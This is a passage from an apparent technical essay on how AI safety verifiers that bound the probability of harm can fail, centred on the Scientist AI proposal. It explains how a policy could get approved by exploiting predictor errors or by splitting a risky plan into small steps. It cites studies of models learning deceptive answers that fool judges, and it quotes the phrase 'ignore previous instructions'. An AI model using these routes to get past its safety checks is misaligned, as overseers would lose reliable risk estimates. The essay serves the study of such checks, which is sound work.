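How much the freedom to choose a decomposition lowers the bound depends on how the choice is made. A proof search looks for any derivation that puts the probability of harm below the threshold, and it stops when it finds one. This directly favours understatement, because if the action is too risky, a derivation can succeed only if its figure is too low. The finished proof contains no record of the failed attempts.

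Checking the proof doesn't reveal the error, because every step may apply the chain rule or the union bound correctly. The error is in the premises, which are the predictor's answers. With a coherent model, the same search would never find a bound below 1 percent on a 3 percent risk, however long it ran, because a valid upper bound can't be lower than the risk itself.

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) gives a formula for language models that generate many answers and keep one that passes an imperfect check. If each answer passes with probability q, at least one of N passes with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. Here q is the probability that a single decomposition passes, which is about 0.0007 for an action with the 3 percent risk in the table. If one proposed action in ten carries this risk and the others are safe and always pass, fewer than one in 10,000 approved actions are risky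 when the verifier tries one decomposition per action, but about one in 19 are when it tries a thousand.

Some selection remains even with a single decomposition, because only approved actions go ahead. In a case from Hu and Tang that carries over to harm bounds, the correct log-odds are one standard deviation above the threshold. A single figure then passes about 16 percent of the time, and the figures that pass are too low by 1.53 standard deviations on average. An auditor who compared the predictor's figures with the truth for all proposed actions would miss this large bias, because it appears only when the approved actions are examined separately.

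### A policy that needs approval

A policy is the part of an AI system that chooses actions. If developers train it to propose actions that the verifier approves, it can succeed by proposing safer actions or by proposing actions whose risk the predictor understates, and training rewards both equally. The second method can work even if the policy cannot choose the decomposition, since it can look for actions for which the verifier's usual decomposition gives a low bound. If it can also submit its own argument for safety, it can search over actions and decompositions together.

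*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates (2026)* describes a stronger form of the problem. A reward-seeking model optimizes for what it believes its grader rewards, so its behaviour should change when those beliefs change. Such a model might not need trial and error to find each loophole. If it came to believe that the verifier adds up rounded answers, it could start proposing plans whose dangers divide into many small parts.

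Researchers have studied similar pressure on learned evaluators, models that score other models' output. The simplest method, best-of-N selection, generates N candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) deliberately corrupted an evaluator's highest scores and found that best-of-N became more prone to the winner's curse as N grew.

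Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Whether or Where?* that the point at which more search starts to do harm depends on how often the evaluator makes extreme errors. If its errors are normally distributed and unrelated to the candidates' true quality, more search keeps helping. If extreme errors are common enough, the benefit eventually disappears and the winner is no better than a random candidate. Search can even do worse than chance if the errors are largest for the worst candidates. This last case is worrying for a harm bound because a predictor may well be least reliable about unfamiliar and dangerous plans.

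Failures were rare on real data. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of tasks and learned evaluators, with 32 candidate answers per question, and found failures only in code generation. But a small search cannot rule out failures in a larger one. They also proved that a defect in the top fraction δ of an evaluator's scores has little effect until the number of candidates reaches about 1/δ. An audit of a hundred random decompositions would therefore probably miss a flaw that affects one in 10,000, while a long search would probably find it.

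Selection also inflates scores when a system repeatedly revises itself. Hu and Tang had language models rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of test questions. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on new questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Using more questions made each score less noisy, so selection inflated it less.

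Training against an evaluator can go further, because the model can learn a strategy that works on many questions. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models against small judges, then scored them with a larger reference judge. When the small judges gave a score without reasoning first, the training score kept rising while the reference score began to fall. Models trained against judges that reasoned first got high reference scores, but they had learned to write deceptive answers that fooled the reference judge as well. A second judge therefore offers limited protection if the same tricks work on both.

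Optimization against an imperfect evaluator doesn't always end badly. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models on medical, legal and financial tasks with verifiers of varying quality. One inexpensive verifier produced models that scored, on average, only one percentage point below those from the best verifier in each setting. Very weak verifiers sometimes did harm, but a verifier that agreed more closely with the reference judges did not always train a better model. These results are average scores, though, and a model can earn a good average while giving a few terrible answers, which are the cases where a harm bound with a threshold of 1 percent has to hold.

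No published experiment seems to have tested selection over decompositions of a harm event. In the studies of learned evaluators, the optimizer chooses the answer but not how the evaluator breaks up the question. Potash fixed one or two decompositions per question in advance. Andrews and Sarkar come closest because they search for the most profitable Dutch book, but their search involves no harm event or threshold. A direct test would take harms of known probability, let a search choose among a growing number of decompositions, and record how far the lowest bound falls below the true probability. Without such a test, the table above is only a calculation from assumptions.

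### A proposer trained for accuracy

The Explainer in Scientist AI also chooses decompositions, but it is trained to approximate the posterior. Bengio and colleagues rule out any training signal that rewards a Predictor for the consequences of its answers, and nothing in the training favours explanations that make harm look unlikely. If the requirements hold, the Explainer's choice should resemble an ordinary draw from the possible decompositions rather than the one that gives the lowest bound out of a thousand.

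Averaging over a small sample can still understate rare harms. Suppose a relief valve is corroded with probability 0.02. The tank bursts with probability 0.9 if the valve is corroded and 0.0005 if it isn't, so the correct risk is about 1.8 percent. The Explainer proposes the right latent statement, "the valve is corroded", and the system samples its truth value twenty times using the Predictor's probability of 0.02. In two-thirds of runs, none of the twenty samples has a corroded valve, and the estimated risk is 0.05 percent. In the other third, the estimate is 4.5 percent or more.

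These estimates are right on average, but most of them are far too low. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) gives the rule that an event of probability μ turns up about once in 1/μ samples. Estimating that probability accurately takes many more. According to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), it takes about 100,000 samples to estimate a probability of 0.1 percent to within a tenth of its value. If software around the Predictor repeated a twenty-sample average until the action passed, the action would usually pass on the first or second attempt. Retrying in this way gives the same result as a proof search, even when the proposer is honest.

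Bengio and colleagues partly guard against this by requiring the surrounding software to make every choice according to explicit criteria that people can audit. One criterion they accept is to prefer the candidate output with the lower predicted probability of harm. This is sensible because candidates can differ in risk, but it also exposes the selected output's estimate to the optimizer's curse.

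Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous Predictor is unlikely to arise by accident, because it would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated pattern across many queries. In their example, a chatbot harms 100 users over 100 safety-critical turns each. If one Predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. But a search over decompositions can exploit errors that are scattered at random, because it selects the ones that lower the harm bound. An honest Predictor is therefore not enough if something else chooses the queries. The argument was not meant to cover this case, since Bengio and colleagues exclude harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes.

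### Splitting a plan over time

A policy can also divide a plan into many small steps. Scientist AI's safety check, the guardrail, applies to one output at a time. Its margin, α, limits how much releasing that output may add to the log-odds of H. Bengio and colleagues set a separate limit, A_safe, on how much all releases together may increase the log-odds of H compared with releasing nothing.

Suppose that α is 0.1 and that each of a hundred releases adds 0.05 to the log-odds of harm. Every release passes, but together they add 5, which multiplies the odds by 148. A risk of 0.01 percent becomes about 1.5 percent. If every release added just under 0.1, the risk would become almost 69 percent.

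The per-release check misses this because its baseline changes with each release. If the context includes the earlier outputs, the guardrail compares the hundredth release with a world in which the other ninety-nine have already gone out. The first and last releases each add 0.05 to the log-odds, but the first raises the risk by only about 0.0005 percentage points, while the last raises it by 0.07 points, over a hundred times as much.

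The same plan would fail at the first step if it were divided into ten steps of 0.5. The need for approval therefore favours policies that take small steps, just as a proof search favours decompositions that give low bounds. But here the problem can arise even if the predictor is coherent and all its answers are correct, because the limit applies to each step while the harm depends on the whole plan.

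Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that "many locally acceptable releases could in principle compose into a larger trajectory-level effect", and say that the relation between the two limits must be established for a concrete deployment. One option is to divide the total allowance among the releases in advance. If A_safe were 0.1 and the system would make a hundred releases, an equal split would let each add at most 0.001. Another option is to keep a running total and stop when the allowance is used up.

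Both options require the predictor to measure very small changes. Even GPT-6.1 Sol, the most coherent model in Potash's study, had an average gap of 0.08 log-odds between its direct answers and its decompositions, eighty times the allowance of 0.001. The error may be smaller when comparing release with withholding, because the two queries are nearly identical and some of their errors should cancel, but any consistent bias adds up. If the predictor understated each of a hundred increases by 0.02 log-odds, the running total would be too low by 2, and the true odds of harm would be about seven times the odds implied by the total.

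## Train the predictor towards one posterior and add a margin

Bengio and colleagues accept that the Scientist AI Predictor will be incoherent, but they treat its incoherence as approximation error. The training target is a single posterior, which is coherent by definition. More computation should bring the Predictor's answers closer to that posterior, and a safety margin can cover the remaining error. If this works, training would bring the gas company's conflicting figures closer together, and a search over decompositions would find little inconsistency to exploit.

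### One target for every answer

Training adjusts Scientist AI's Predictor to reduce its loss, which an objective function, J, calculates from the complete table of the Predictor's answers. Bengio and colleagues require J to be zero if every answer equals the posterior probability and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore always positive for incoherent answers and for answers that are coherent but wrong, so the Predictor cannot reach the minimum just by being consistent.

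This requirement does not specify the formula for J. In the safety argument, J should also be a weighted average of losses on individual queries, with a minimum total weight on queries about harm.

Ordinary language models are instead trained to predict text, and *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) shows that even a perfect predictor can be incoherent. Suppose half the training texts come from an author who asserts a claim and half from an author who denies it. Seventy percent of the first author's texts are formal, but only 30 percent of the second author's are. A perfect predictor of these texts gives the claim a probability of 0.7 after a formal question and 0.3 after an informal one. More data or a larger network wouldn't close this gap, because both answers are correct predictions of the text.

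Scientist AI's training data would separate the statement "Author A wrote X" from X itself, whose truth the Predictor has to infer. Both authors' texts are then evidence about the same statement, and the style of a question is no reason to change that statement's probability. This is a good reason to expect a trained Predictor to be more coherent than today's chatbots, but it is still a prediction, because the case for Scientist AI is theoretical and Bengio and colleagues leave much of the empirical testing to future work.

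### Measuring inconsistency

The idea of training as the removal of inconsistencies comes from *Loss as the Inconsistency of a Probabilistic Dependency Graph* (Richardson, 2022). Richardson also co-wrote the Scientist AI paper. A probabilistic dependency graph consists of variables joined by arrows, and each arrow carries a table of probabilities for one variable given another. Unlike a belief network, the graph can hold two tables that disagree about the same variable. Each table also has a weight that represents the modeller's confidence in it.

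The graph's inconsistency is the lowest weighted sum of misfits to its tables that any joint distribution over the variables can achieve. Each table's misfit is the relative entropy, which is the average extra logarithmic loss from predicting with the table when the world follows the joint distribution. The sum multiplies each misfit by the table's weight. The inconsistency is zero if one distribution fits every table.

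In the simplest case, a model gives a leak a probability of 0.10, and then a leak occurs. The only distribution that fits the observation makes the leak certain, so the inconsistency is −ln 0.10, or about 2.3. This is the logarithmic loss that language models already train on. Richardson proves that, for a whole dataset held with infinite confidence, the inconsistency equals the standard training loss minus a constant. Ordinary training therefore reduces the inconsistency between a model and its data, and the same measure can cover inconsistency between a model's own answers.

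If we treat the gas company's figures of 0.008 and 0.020 as two equally weighted beliefs about H, the distribution that fits them best gives H a probability of 0.0127, and the inconsistency is 0.0027. Two beliefs of 0.39 and 0.61 are about equally far apart in log-odds, but their inconsistency is 0.050, about eighteen times as large. If a network is trained to reduce this measure, resolving a disagreement about a rare harm would reduce it much less than resolving one about an event that is about as likely as not. The weights could correct for this, but someone would have to set them with rare harms in mind.

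Richardson also proves that adding a belief never makes a graph less inconsistent. The inconsistency of any part is therefore a lower limit on that of the whole, which is useful because checking the whole is impractical. Dragonevskiy notes that deciding whether a complete set of answers is coherent is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. Checks on small groups of answers are fast but can miss conflicts. Suppose a predictor gives each of three events a probability of 0.5 and is certain that, in every pair, exactly one event will happen. Each pair is coherent, but all three together are not, because at least two of the events must have the same outcome.

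Dragonevskiy predicts that training on small groups will improve coherence on new groups of the same size, but not on larger ones. A long proof may combine more answers than any training check did.

### Direct and averaged answers

The Predictor can answer directly or average over latent statements that the Explainer chooses. The Explainer also chooses how to factor the statements' joint probability. The system can average the results from several sets of statements.

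Training also uses latent statements, which nobody has observed. When the Predictor uses one to explain an observation, the loss also corrects the probability it gives that statement. The network thus learns about facts not directly recorded in its data, and its answers become tied to each other. Bengio and colleagues expect averaging to improve coherence, much as a proof sketch can justify more confidence in a conjecture than a first impression.

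They write Q(y | x) for the final answer, whichever method produced it. With an exact posterior, both methods give the same number. But the gas company's predictor gives 0.015 directly and 0.0118 when averaged over shifts, so a margin has to cover the method the system actually uses.

### The guardrail

The guardrail allows an answer to add at most α to the log-odds of H. To check this, it queries the Predictor for the probability of H if the system releases the answer and the probability of H if the system withholds it. Both queries treat the decision as an intervention, so they measure the effects of releasing the answer rather than what someone could infer from learning that the system had released it. If release appears to lower the log-odds, the guardrail counts the increase as zero.

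If the risk is 1.0 percent when the answer is withheld and 1.2 percent when it is released, the increase is 0.18, and a guardrail with α = 0.1 withholds the answer. If the risk is 10 percent either way, the increase is zero and the guardrail releases the answer. The guardrail therefore limits added risk, whereas the gas company's threshold limits total risk. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding is the cautious choice, so a controller that must act to stop a tank from overflowing would need a separate analysis.

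Comparing two similar queries lets their shared errors cancel, but only if the system computes both in the same way. Suppose the chain rule gives a harm probability of 0.008 for releasing an answer when it starts from the leak, and 0.020 for withholding the answer when it starts from the alarm. Release then appears to lower the log-odds of harm by 0.93. If these errors stayed the same, an answer could raise the true log-odds by 0.9 and still seem to add no risk. The software should therefore use the same latent statements and the same factoring for both queries.

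### The margin rule

Bengio and colleagues give a rule for making decisions with an imperfect Predictor. The rule assumes that the Predictor's answer is within δ of the posterior probability, except with a small probability β. If the answer lies inside an interval and more than δ from both ends, the posterior probability also lies inside the interval, except with probability β. With a threshold of 1 percent and a δ of 0.2 percentage points, a verifier would allow an action only if the Predictor's answer was below 0.8 percent.

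If δ held for every query, the earlier limits on the error of a chain or a sum would hold however many decompositions a search tried. A verifier that added the matching margin would then never approve an action whose posterior risk was above the threshold.

But the margin can make the verifier block everything. The gas company's twelve answers are coherent only with a slack of at least 1.7 percentage points. With δ that large, an answer would have to be below minus 0.7 percent to pass, which is impossible. Blocking everything is safe, but the predictor is useless until training has made it much more accurate.

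The harder problem is finding δ, since nobody can calculate the exact posterior to compare with. Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, an earlier essay, divides the possible errors into three kinds:

- The network may have the right hypotheses but slightly wrong probabilities. Developers could measure its training errors and use them to set confidence intervals.
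- The network may include false hypotheses. This mostly makes the system too cautious.
- The network may miss a plausible hypothesis altogether. This is the dangerous error, because the system can then be confidently wrong about harm.

Sampling from the network will rarely reveal a missing hypothesis, because the network gives it almost no probability. Bengio suggests adding a second, more exploratory sampler and training on all the theories in the scientific literature, so that the system misses only what people have also missed. More computation could in principle reduce all these errors to zero. The 2026 paper leaves quantifying the remaining error to future work.

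Coherence tests can prove that δ is too small but not that it is large enough, because answers that agree may share the same error.

Bengio and colleagues also note that "the posterior probability of H is below 1 percent" is either true or false, so a verifier could query the Predictor about it. An answer near 0.5 would show that the Predictor hasn't done enough computation to decide. But a confident answer comes from the same network, so it may reflect the same errors.

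### Hiding a risk in a chain of steps

A low estimate of harm could come from a hidden process in the network that steers its safety judgments while its other answers remain plausible. Bengio and colleagues argue that averaged answers make such steering harder, because the Predictor has to evaluate every step of the explanation and training corrects each step. If all the steps match the posterior, so does the conclusion, apart from sampling error. A false conclusion therefore requires at least one false step, which adds to the loss.

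The extra loss can be substantial. Suppose a disaster requires ten conditions, each with a posterior probability of 0.7 given the ones before it. The risk is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8 percent. If the Predictor outputs 0.63 at every step, the estimated risk falls to 0.98 percent, below a threshold of 1 percent. With logarithmic loss, each wrong output adds 0.011 to the expected loss, or 0.11 for all ten. Outputting 0.98 percent directly for the whole disaster would add only 0.012, about a ninth as much.

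However, J averages over a huge number of queries. If those ten steps carry a millionth of the total weight, they add only about 0.00000001 to J, and training may never remove an error that small. The argument is more convincing against a hidden process that has to distort thousands of judgments, since each distortion would add to J. A search over decompositions adds nothing to J, because it leaves the network unchanged and picks out errors that training has failed to remove.

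### Dangerous predictors should be rare

Training could still produce a dangerous Predictor by chance. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than A_safe. Their main theorem bounds the probability that training produces one by the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous networks in any band when the possible untrained networks are sorted into narrow bands by their loss. The second is the largest factor by which training increases the dangerous share within any band. If the first is one in a billion and the second is a thousand, training produces a dangerous Predictor with probability at most one in a million.

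They expect the first number to be tiny because of geometry. A Predictor's errors can be represented as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each independent way to be wrong. If all directions are equally likely, and 10,000 of a million dimensions matter for a particular harm, those 10,000 contain 1 percent of the squared error on average. By the formula in the paper's appendix, they contain 2 percent or more in fewer than one Predictor in 10⁸⁴⁹. If danger requires such a concentration, almost no Predictor is dangerous, even among those with the same loss.

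The second number should be small because nothing in the training rewards a Predictor for what happens after its deployment. But we can't calculate either number directly, and the geometry is less reassuring if harmful errors lie in directions where J barely changes. Red teams could refute the claim by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar losses, but failing to find them wouldn't prove it.

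A search, however, can exploit scattered errors, and a typical Predictor in the geometric picture has 10,000 harm-related errors, perhaps half of which understate the risk. Whether a Predictor is defined as dangerous depends only on the effect of deploying it, not on whether its errors are coordinated. If the deployment includes such a search, most imperfect Predictors may be dangerous. The first number would then be close to one, and the theorem would remain true but give no protection.

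Bengio and colleagues declare adversarial queries out of scope. They do describe a partial defence, in which Scientist AI treats a text such as "ignore previous instructions" as a record that somebody wrote it, not as a command. This may stop some attacks, but a proof search can find a low figure using only legitimate queries.

### Which queries the accuracy claim covers

The claim that the Predictor will be accurate also depends on who chooses the queries. Bengio and colleagues assume that, as training continues, the Predictor's error falls below a shrinking limit on all but a vanishing share of the queries it receives in deployment. They use this assumption to prove that confident mistakes become rare. For example, if the Predictor gives a harm a probability below 1 percent when the posterior gives it more than 2 percent, the error is more than one percentage point, so the share of such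 answers must also shrink towards zero.

Rare mistakes may still exist, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, and a long search could find the ones that lower the harm bound.

The assumption concerns the queries that the deployed system actually selects, so if the system includes a proof search, the search's queries count too. Including them makes the assumption much stronger. It uses one distribution of queries that stays the same throughout training, but a search for low figures concentrates on the Predictor's errors, and when training removes one error, the search can move on to another. The assumption is a plausible claim about how well a network generalizes to ordinary queries, but applying it to a search comes close to assuming that there are no loopholes to find, which is what the verifier needed to establish.

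### Bounds that need an exact posterior

The earlier harm bounds have a similar gap. In their 2024 work on Bayesian oracles, Bengio and colleagues proved upper bounds on the probability of harm under the true theory of the world, which is unknown. The more general bound ranks theories by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm under any of the kept theories. The probability that it ever fails is at most a chosen δ, provided α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight.

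The proof uses exact posterior weights. These could be computed in the accompanying experiment because there were only 1,024 possible theories. An agent chose among ten actions, and an episode ended in an explosion if the reward was too high. With equal prior weights and a failure probability of 5 percent, α would have to be below 0.00005. The guardrail rejected almost every action when α was close to zero, but when α was close to one it rarely rejected any and explosions were frequent.

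A network that learns the posterior might give too little weight to the one theory that predicts harm. The bound would then leave that theory out, and the highest probability among the others could be too low. Bengio and colleagues list estimating posteriors and the effect of approximation error as open problems. They also ask how to ensure that the agent proposing actions "has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator". The margin rule of 2026 corrects for an error of known size, but it doesn't address such loopholes.

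### Training for self-consistency

Several groups have begun to train models directly for consistent answers. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many failures become visible only when someone compares a model's answers across related inputs, while standard training scores each answer separately. One of their proposals adds a weighted consistency score to the ordinary objective. For probabilities, if A and B can't both happen, the score could penalize the squared gap between the model's probability for "A or B" and the sum of its probabilities for A and B.

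A predictor can satisfy a consistency score and still be useless. For example, one that gives every harm a probability of zero obeys all the addition rules for harms and their parts. Pres and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the ordinary objective alongside the consistency score. Dragonevskiy found that half the training runs without a calibration term collapsed into uninformative answers.

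Training for consistency can also change either of the two things that disagree. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trains a model so that its descriptions of its own behaviour match what it does. If the model states a rule but breaks it, training may change the behaviour or relax the rule. Similarly, the gas company's predictor could reconcile 0.008 and 0.020 by raising the first figure or lowering the second, and a pure consistency score doesn't favour the safer choice.

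Making answers coherent need not reduce their overall accuracy. Dragonevskiy extends a known result that moving a set of answers to the nearest coherent set, measured by squared distance, reduces their total squared error whatever happens. For the three stock-return probabilities from Andrews and Sarkar, the total falls by at least 0.00037. However, an individual answer, possibly the one about harm, can still get worse, because the guarantee covers only the total.

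In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a self-consistency loss on two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. They had each model answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in view. A coherent forecaster should not expect its probabilities to drift in a particular direction, because if it did, it could adjust them at once. In an example with Llama, the probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The self-consistency loss trains the early probabilities to match the later ones.

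This training greatly reduced the drift in both models and barely changed Llama's accuracy. Its effect on calibration, the match between stated confidence and success, was mixed. On science questions, Llama's calibration error was 0.125 when it answered directly without the training. After training, the error was 0.194 with one sample answer in the prompt and 0.085 with five. Kim and colleagues conclude that this kind of coherence is necessary for valid Bayesian inference but doesn't ensure good calibration. Because the loss uses the model's own later answers as its target, it can stabilize a false belief as easily as a true one.

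## Build the world model as one explicit joint distribution

Developers can store a single joint probability distribution and calculate every answer from it, instead of training a predictor to give consistent answers. A joint distribution assigns a probability to every combination of values for a fixed list of variables, such as whether a leak occurs and whether the alarm works. Answers calculated exactly from it are coherent even if the distribution fits the world badly.

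A search through a thousand exact decompositions of an event therefore gives the same probability every time. Union bounds can still differ, but all are valid upper bounds, so the search can keep the lowest.

### Four ways to store a distribution

A full table for thirty yes-or-no variables would need over a billion numbers, so practical models rely on structure. Bayesian networks, which Chan and Darwiche studied under the name belief networks, need only a small table for each variable. If no variable has more than three direct influences, thirty variables need at most 240 numbers. Multiplying the tables together gives the joint distribution.

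A probabilistic circuit is a calculation built from products and weighted sums. Suppose the night shift has weight 0.3 and the day shift 0.7. A leak has probability 0.2 at night and 0.05 by day, and an alarm failure has probability 0.1 at night and 0.02 by day. Within each shift, the two events are independent. The probability of both is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0067. To find the probability of a leak whether or not the alarm fails, the software replaces the alarm's probabilities with 1 and repeats the calculation, which gives 0.095. Any such query takes a single pass if each product joins parts with no variables in common and each sum joins parts about the same variables.

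Engineers model systems that change over time as Markov decision processes, which specify a set of states and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the next state. A program called a probabilistic model checker solves one equation per state to find the probability of ever reaching a harmful state. Suppose that, each hour, a tank at high pressure returns to normal with probability 0.90, stays high with probability 0.09 and bursts with probability 0.01. The probability x that it bursts before returning to normal satisfies x = 0.01 + 0.09x, so x is about 0.011. If the controller's future actions are unknown, the checker can report the highest probability over all possible ways of choosing them.

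A sequence model generates an outcome piece by piece in one fixed order, assigning each piece a probability given the earlier ones. Language models do this with tokens, so their distribution over strings is coherent even when the probabilities written in their replies are incoherent.

### Bounding a language model's own distribution

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses this distribution over strings to bound the probability that a model's response breaks a rule. A deterministic program, the oracle, checks whether each complete response breaks the rule.

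BEAVER starts from an empty response, which has probability 1. One run of the language model gives the probability of every possible first token. BEAVER then repeatedly picks the most probable unresolved response and either extends it by one token or, if it is complete, sends it to the oracle. If responses with a total probability of 0.60 have passed, 0.10 have failed, and the remaining 0.30 is unresolved, the probability of a violation is between 0.10 and 0.40.

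These limits hold no matter when BEAVER stops or what order it explores in, because the responses don't overlap and their probabilities always add up to 1. The order affects only the speed. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order needs fewer runs of the model to resolve every response above a chosen probability.

The BEAVER paper tested five open-weight models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on 300 prompts for each of three tasks (leaked email addresses, insecure code and toxic text). A prompt counted as risky if the verifier could prove that the probability of a violation was above 10 percent. On toxicity, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a verifier that drew responses at random, with less than a quarter of the model runs. For Llama-3.3-70B, it certified 279 prompts, compared with 34 for the random verifier. On insecure code, it certified only 1.2 times as many.

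Proving that a harm is rare is much harder. On toxicity, the average gap between the upper and lower limits was 22 to 39 percentage points, depending on the model, which is far too wide to show that a harm falls below a 1 percent threshold. The responses in this test were at most 32 tokens long, and the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length.

BEAVER also bounds the probability of a text, whereas a harm bound concerns an event in the world. For example, BEAVER could bound the probability that a controller writes "open the valve", but not the probability that the tank then overflows.

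### The models that guaranteed-safe AI requires

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. Level 0 has no world model, and Level 1 is a black-box simulator learned from data. Level 2 is a learned distribution over causal models, which developers test by checking that it assigns enough probability to models that people have proposed. At Level 3, human experts fully audit the causal models. Level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics, and Level 5 needs no world model because the safety specification covers every possible world.

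Coherence doesn't distinguish these levels, because even a black-box simulator that generates complete histories defines a single distribution. But nobody can read such a simulator's assumptions, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write probabilistic programs, which make random choices and so define a distribution over their possible runs. People could inspect the code, although making its predictions accurate would be difficult.

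For human behaviour, they suggest that the world model list a set of possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities, and that the verifier check every one. This gives up the single joint distribution, but each member of the set is still coherent.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on such models through its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in 2024 under Dalrymple. In the programme's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann calls for a common language that can express and combine many kinds of model, including Markov processes, graphical models such as Bayesian networks, and hybrid automata, which mix discrete switches with continuous physical change. The language should also handle Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can assign a probability. One example specification is an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing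 nothing.

The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifying "gatekeeper". In November 2025 it cancelled an £18 million award for machine-learning research and moved the money to the mathematical tools. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI was advancing faster than expected, so many of the required capabilities would probably arrive without the programme's help. Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

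Safeguarded AI has £59 million in funding and runs until the end of 2027. Its first applications are in cybersecurity, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says the programme is inviting teams to build critical software with machine-checked security proofs, which a separate team will then try to break. Work on broader models continues, and ARIA's *Funded projects* lists a University of York framework for modelling and verifying random processes among the active grants. Software is a good place to start because code has an exact meaning that a proof can refer to. Success with software wouldn't show that anyone can write an accurate joint distribution for a chemical plant and the people who run it.

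### The costs of a single distribution

Calculating exact probabilities from a stored distribution can be infeasible. In a large network with many interlocking influences, a single probability may require a sum over exponentially many combinations of variable values, and no known method avoids this in every case. *Dependency Networks for Collaborative Filtering and Data Visualization* (Heckerman, Chickering and colleagues, 2013) notes that Bayesian networks learned from data are typically too complex for exact calculation. Circuits keep the sums fast, but a complicated distribution may need a very large circuit.

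The usual alternative is to estimate probabilities from random samples. If the software draws a new sample for each query, the errors differ between decompositions, and a search over them can again select the lowest estimate. To prevent this, the software can draw one large sample of complete outcomes and answer every query by counting within it. These estimates are coherent because the frequencies in the sample form a single probability distribution. But the sample may contain no instance of a rare harm, and then every decomposition gives a risk of zero.

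Another problem is that a network can give probabilities only for statements about its own variables, whereas Scientist AI's Predictor accepts any statement. Software must translate a question about "gas drifting towards the school" into the network's variables. If a language model does the translating, the answer may again depend on the wording. Developers could add a variable for the school, but they would then have to build and check a new distribution.

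A coherent model can also be wrong about harm. If the network omits corrosion, so does every decomposition, and a policy can still search for actions whose risk the network understates.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include uncertainty about itself. They add that every strategy for safe AI relies on assumptions about the world, and that an explicit model lets people inspect those assumptions. They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is plausible, but the accurate model might be a neural network that nobody can read. They accept that models of people may involve a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

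### Incompatible conditionals

The joint distribution also needs numerical probabilities. A learned predictor is an obvious source, but its conditional probabilities may be incompatible, meaning that no joint distribution has all of them. The gas company's predictor has this problem. A network built from the leak to the alarm stores the probability of a leak and the probability of an alarm failure given a leak, so H has probability 0.008. A network built from the alarm to the leak gives H a probability of 0.020.

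Both networks can match the predictor's overall probabilities of 0.10 for a leak and 0.04 for an alarm failure. But the first implies that the probability of a leak given a failed alarm is 0.20, while the predictor gives 0.50. The second implies that the probability of a failed alarm given a leak is 0.20, while the predictor gives 0.08. Each network is coherent because its builders left out one of the predictor's conditional probabilities.

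Developers therefore choose between 0.008 and 0.020 when they build the network. This is an improvement because they can choose once, before the AI system proposes any action, and auditors can examine the choice. Developers could build the network in both directions and investigate every large difference, in this case by finding out how often alarms fail during leaks.

However, the network has to stay fixed, because each order of the variables may give a different network. If the software builds a new network for every proposed action, a search over variable orders can find a low figure for harm, just as a search over decompositions did.

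### Dependency networks and the order of updates

Another method, the dependency network, uses all the conditionals, even if they conflict. It has a separate model for each variable, which predicts that variable from all the others. Developers can train each model on its own, as an ordinary prediction task. Gibbs sampling then combines the models. It starts with arbitrary values, redraws one variable at a time from its conditional distribution given the current values of the rest, and records the results over many rounds.

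Heckerman and colleagues expect conditionals learned in this way to be inconsistent. They prove that cycling through the variables in a fixed order still leads to a single long-run distribution if no conditional probability is zero. But if the conditionals are inconsistent, this distribution depends on the order.

In the gas company example, the probability of H depends on the order in which the sampler redraws the variables. Besides the predictor's two conditionals, the sampler needs the probability of an alarm failure without a leak, which the overall probabilities imply is 0.036, and the probability of a leak with a working alarm, which they imply is 0.083. If the sampler redraws the leak first and the alarm second, then records both, in the long run 10 percent of the records contain a leak and the alarm fails in 8 percent of those, so H has probability 0.008. If it redraws the alarm first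 and the leak second, 4 percent of the records contain a failed alarm and half of those contain a leak, so H has probability 0.020.

*GSNs* (2015), a paper on generative stochastic networks, replaces the fixed order with a random choice of which variable to redraw. This can define a joint distribution even if the conditionals are inconsistent. For the gas company, this method gives H a probability of 0.014, halfway between the other two figures.

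| Source of the figures | Alarm failure given a leak | Leak given an alarm failure | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor's answers | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.008 or 0.020 |
| Leak redrawn first, then alarm | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.008 |
| Alarm redrawn first, then leak | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.020 |
| Random updates | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.014 |

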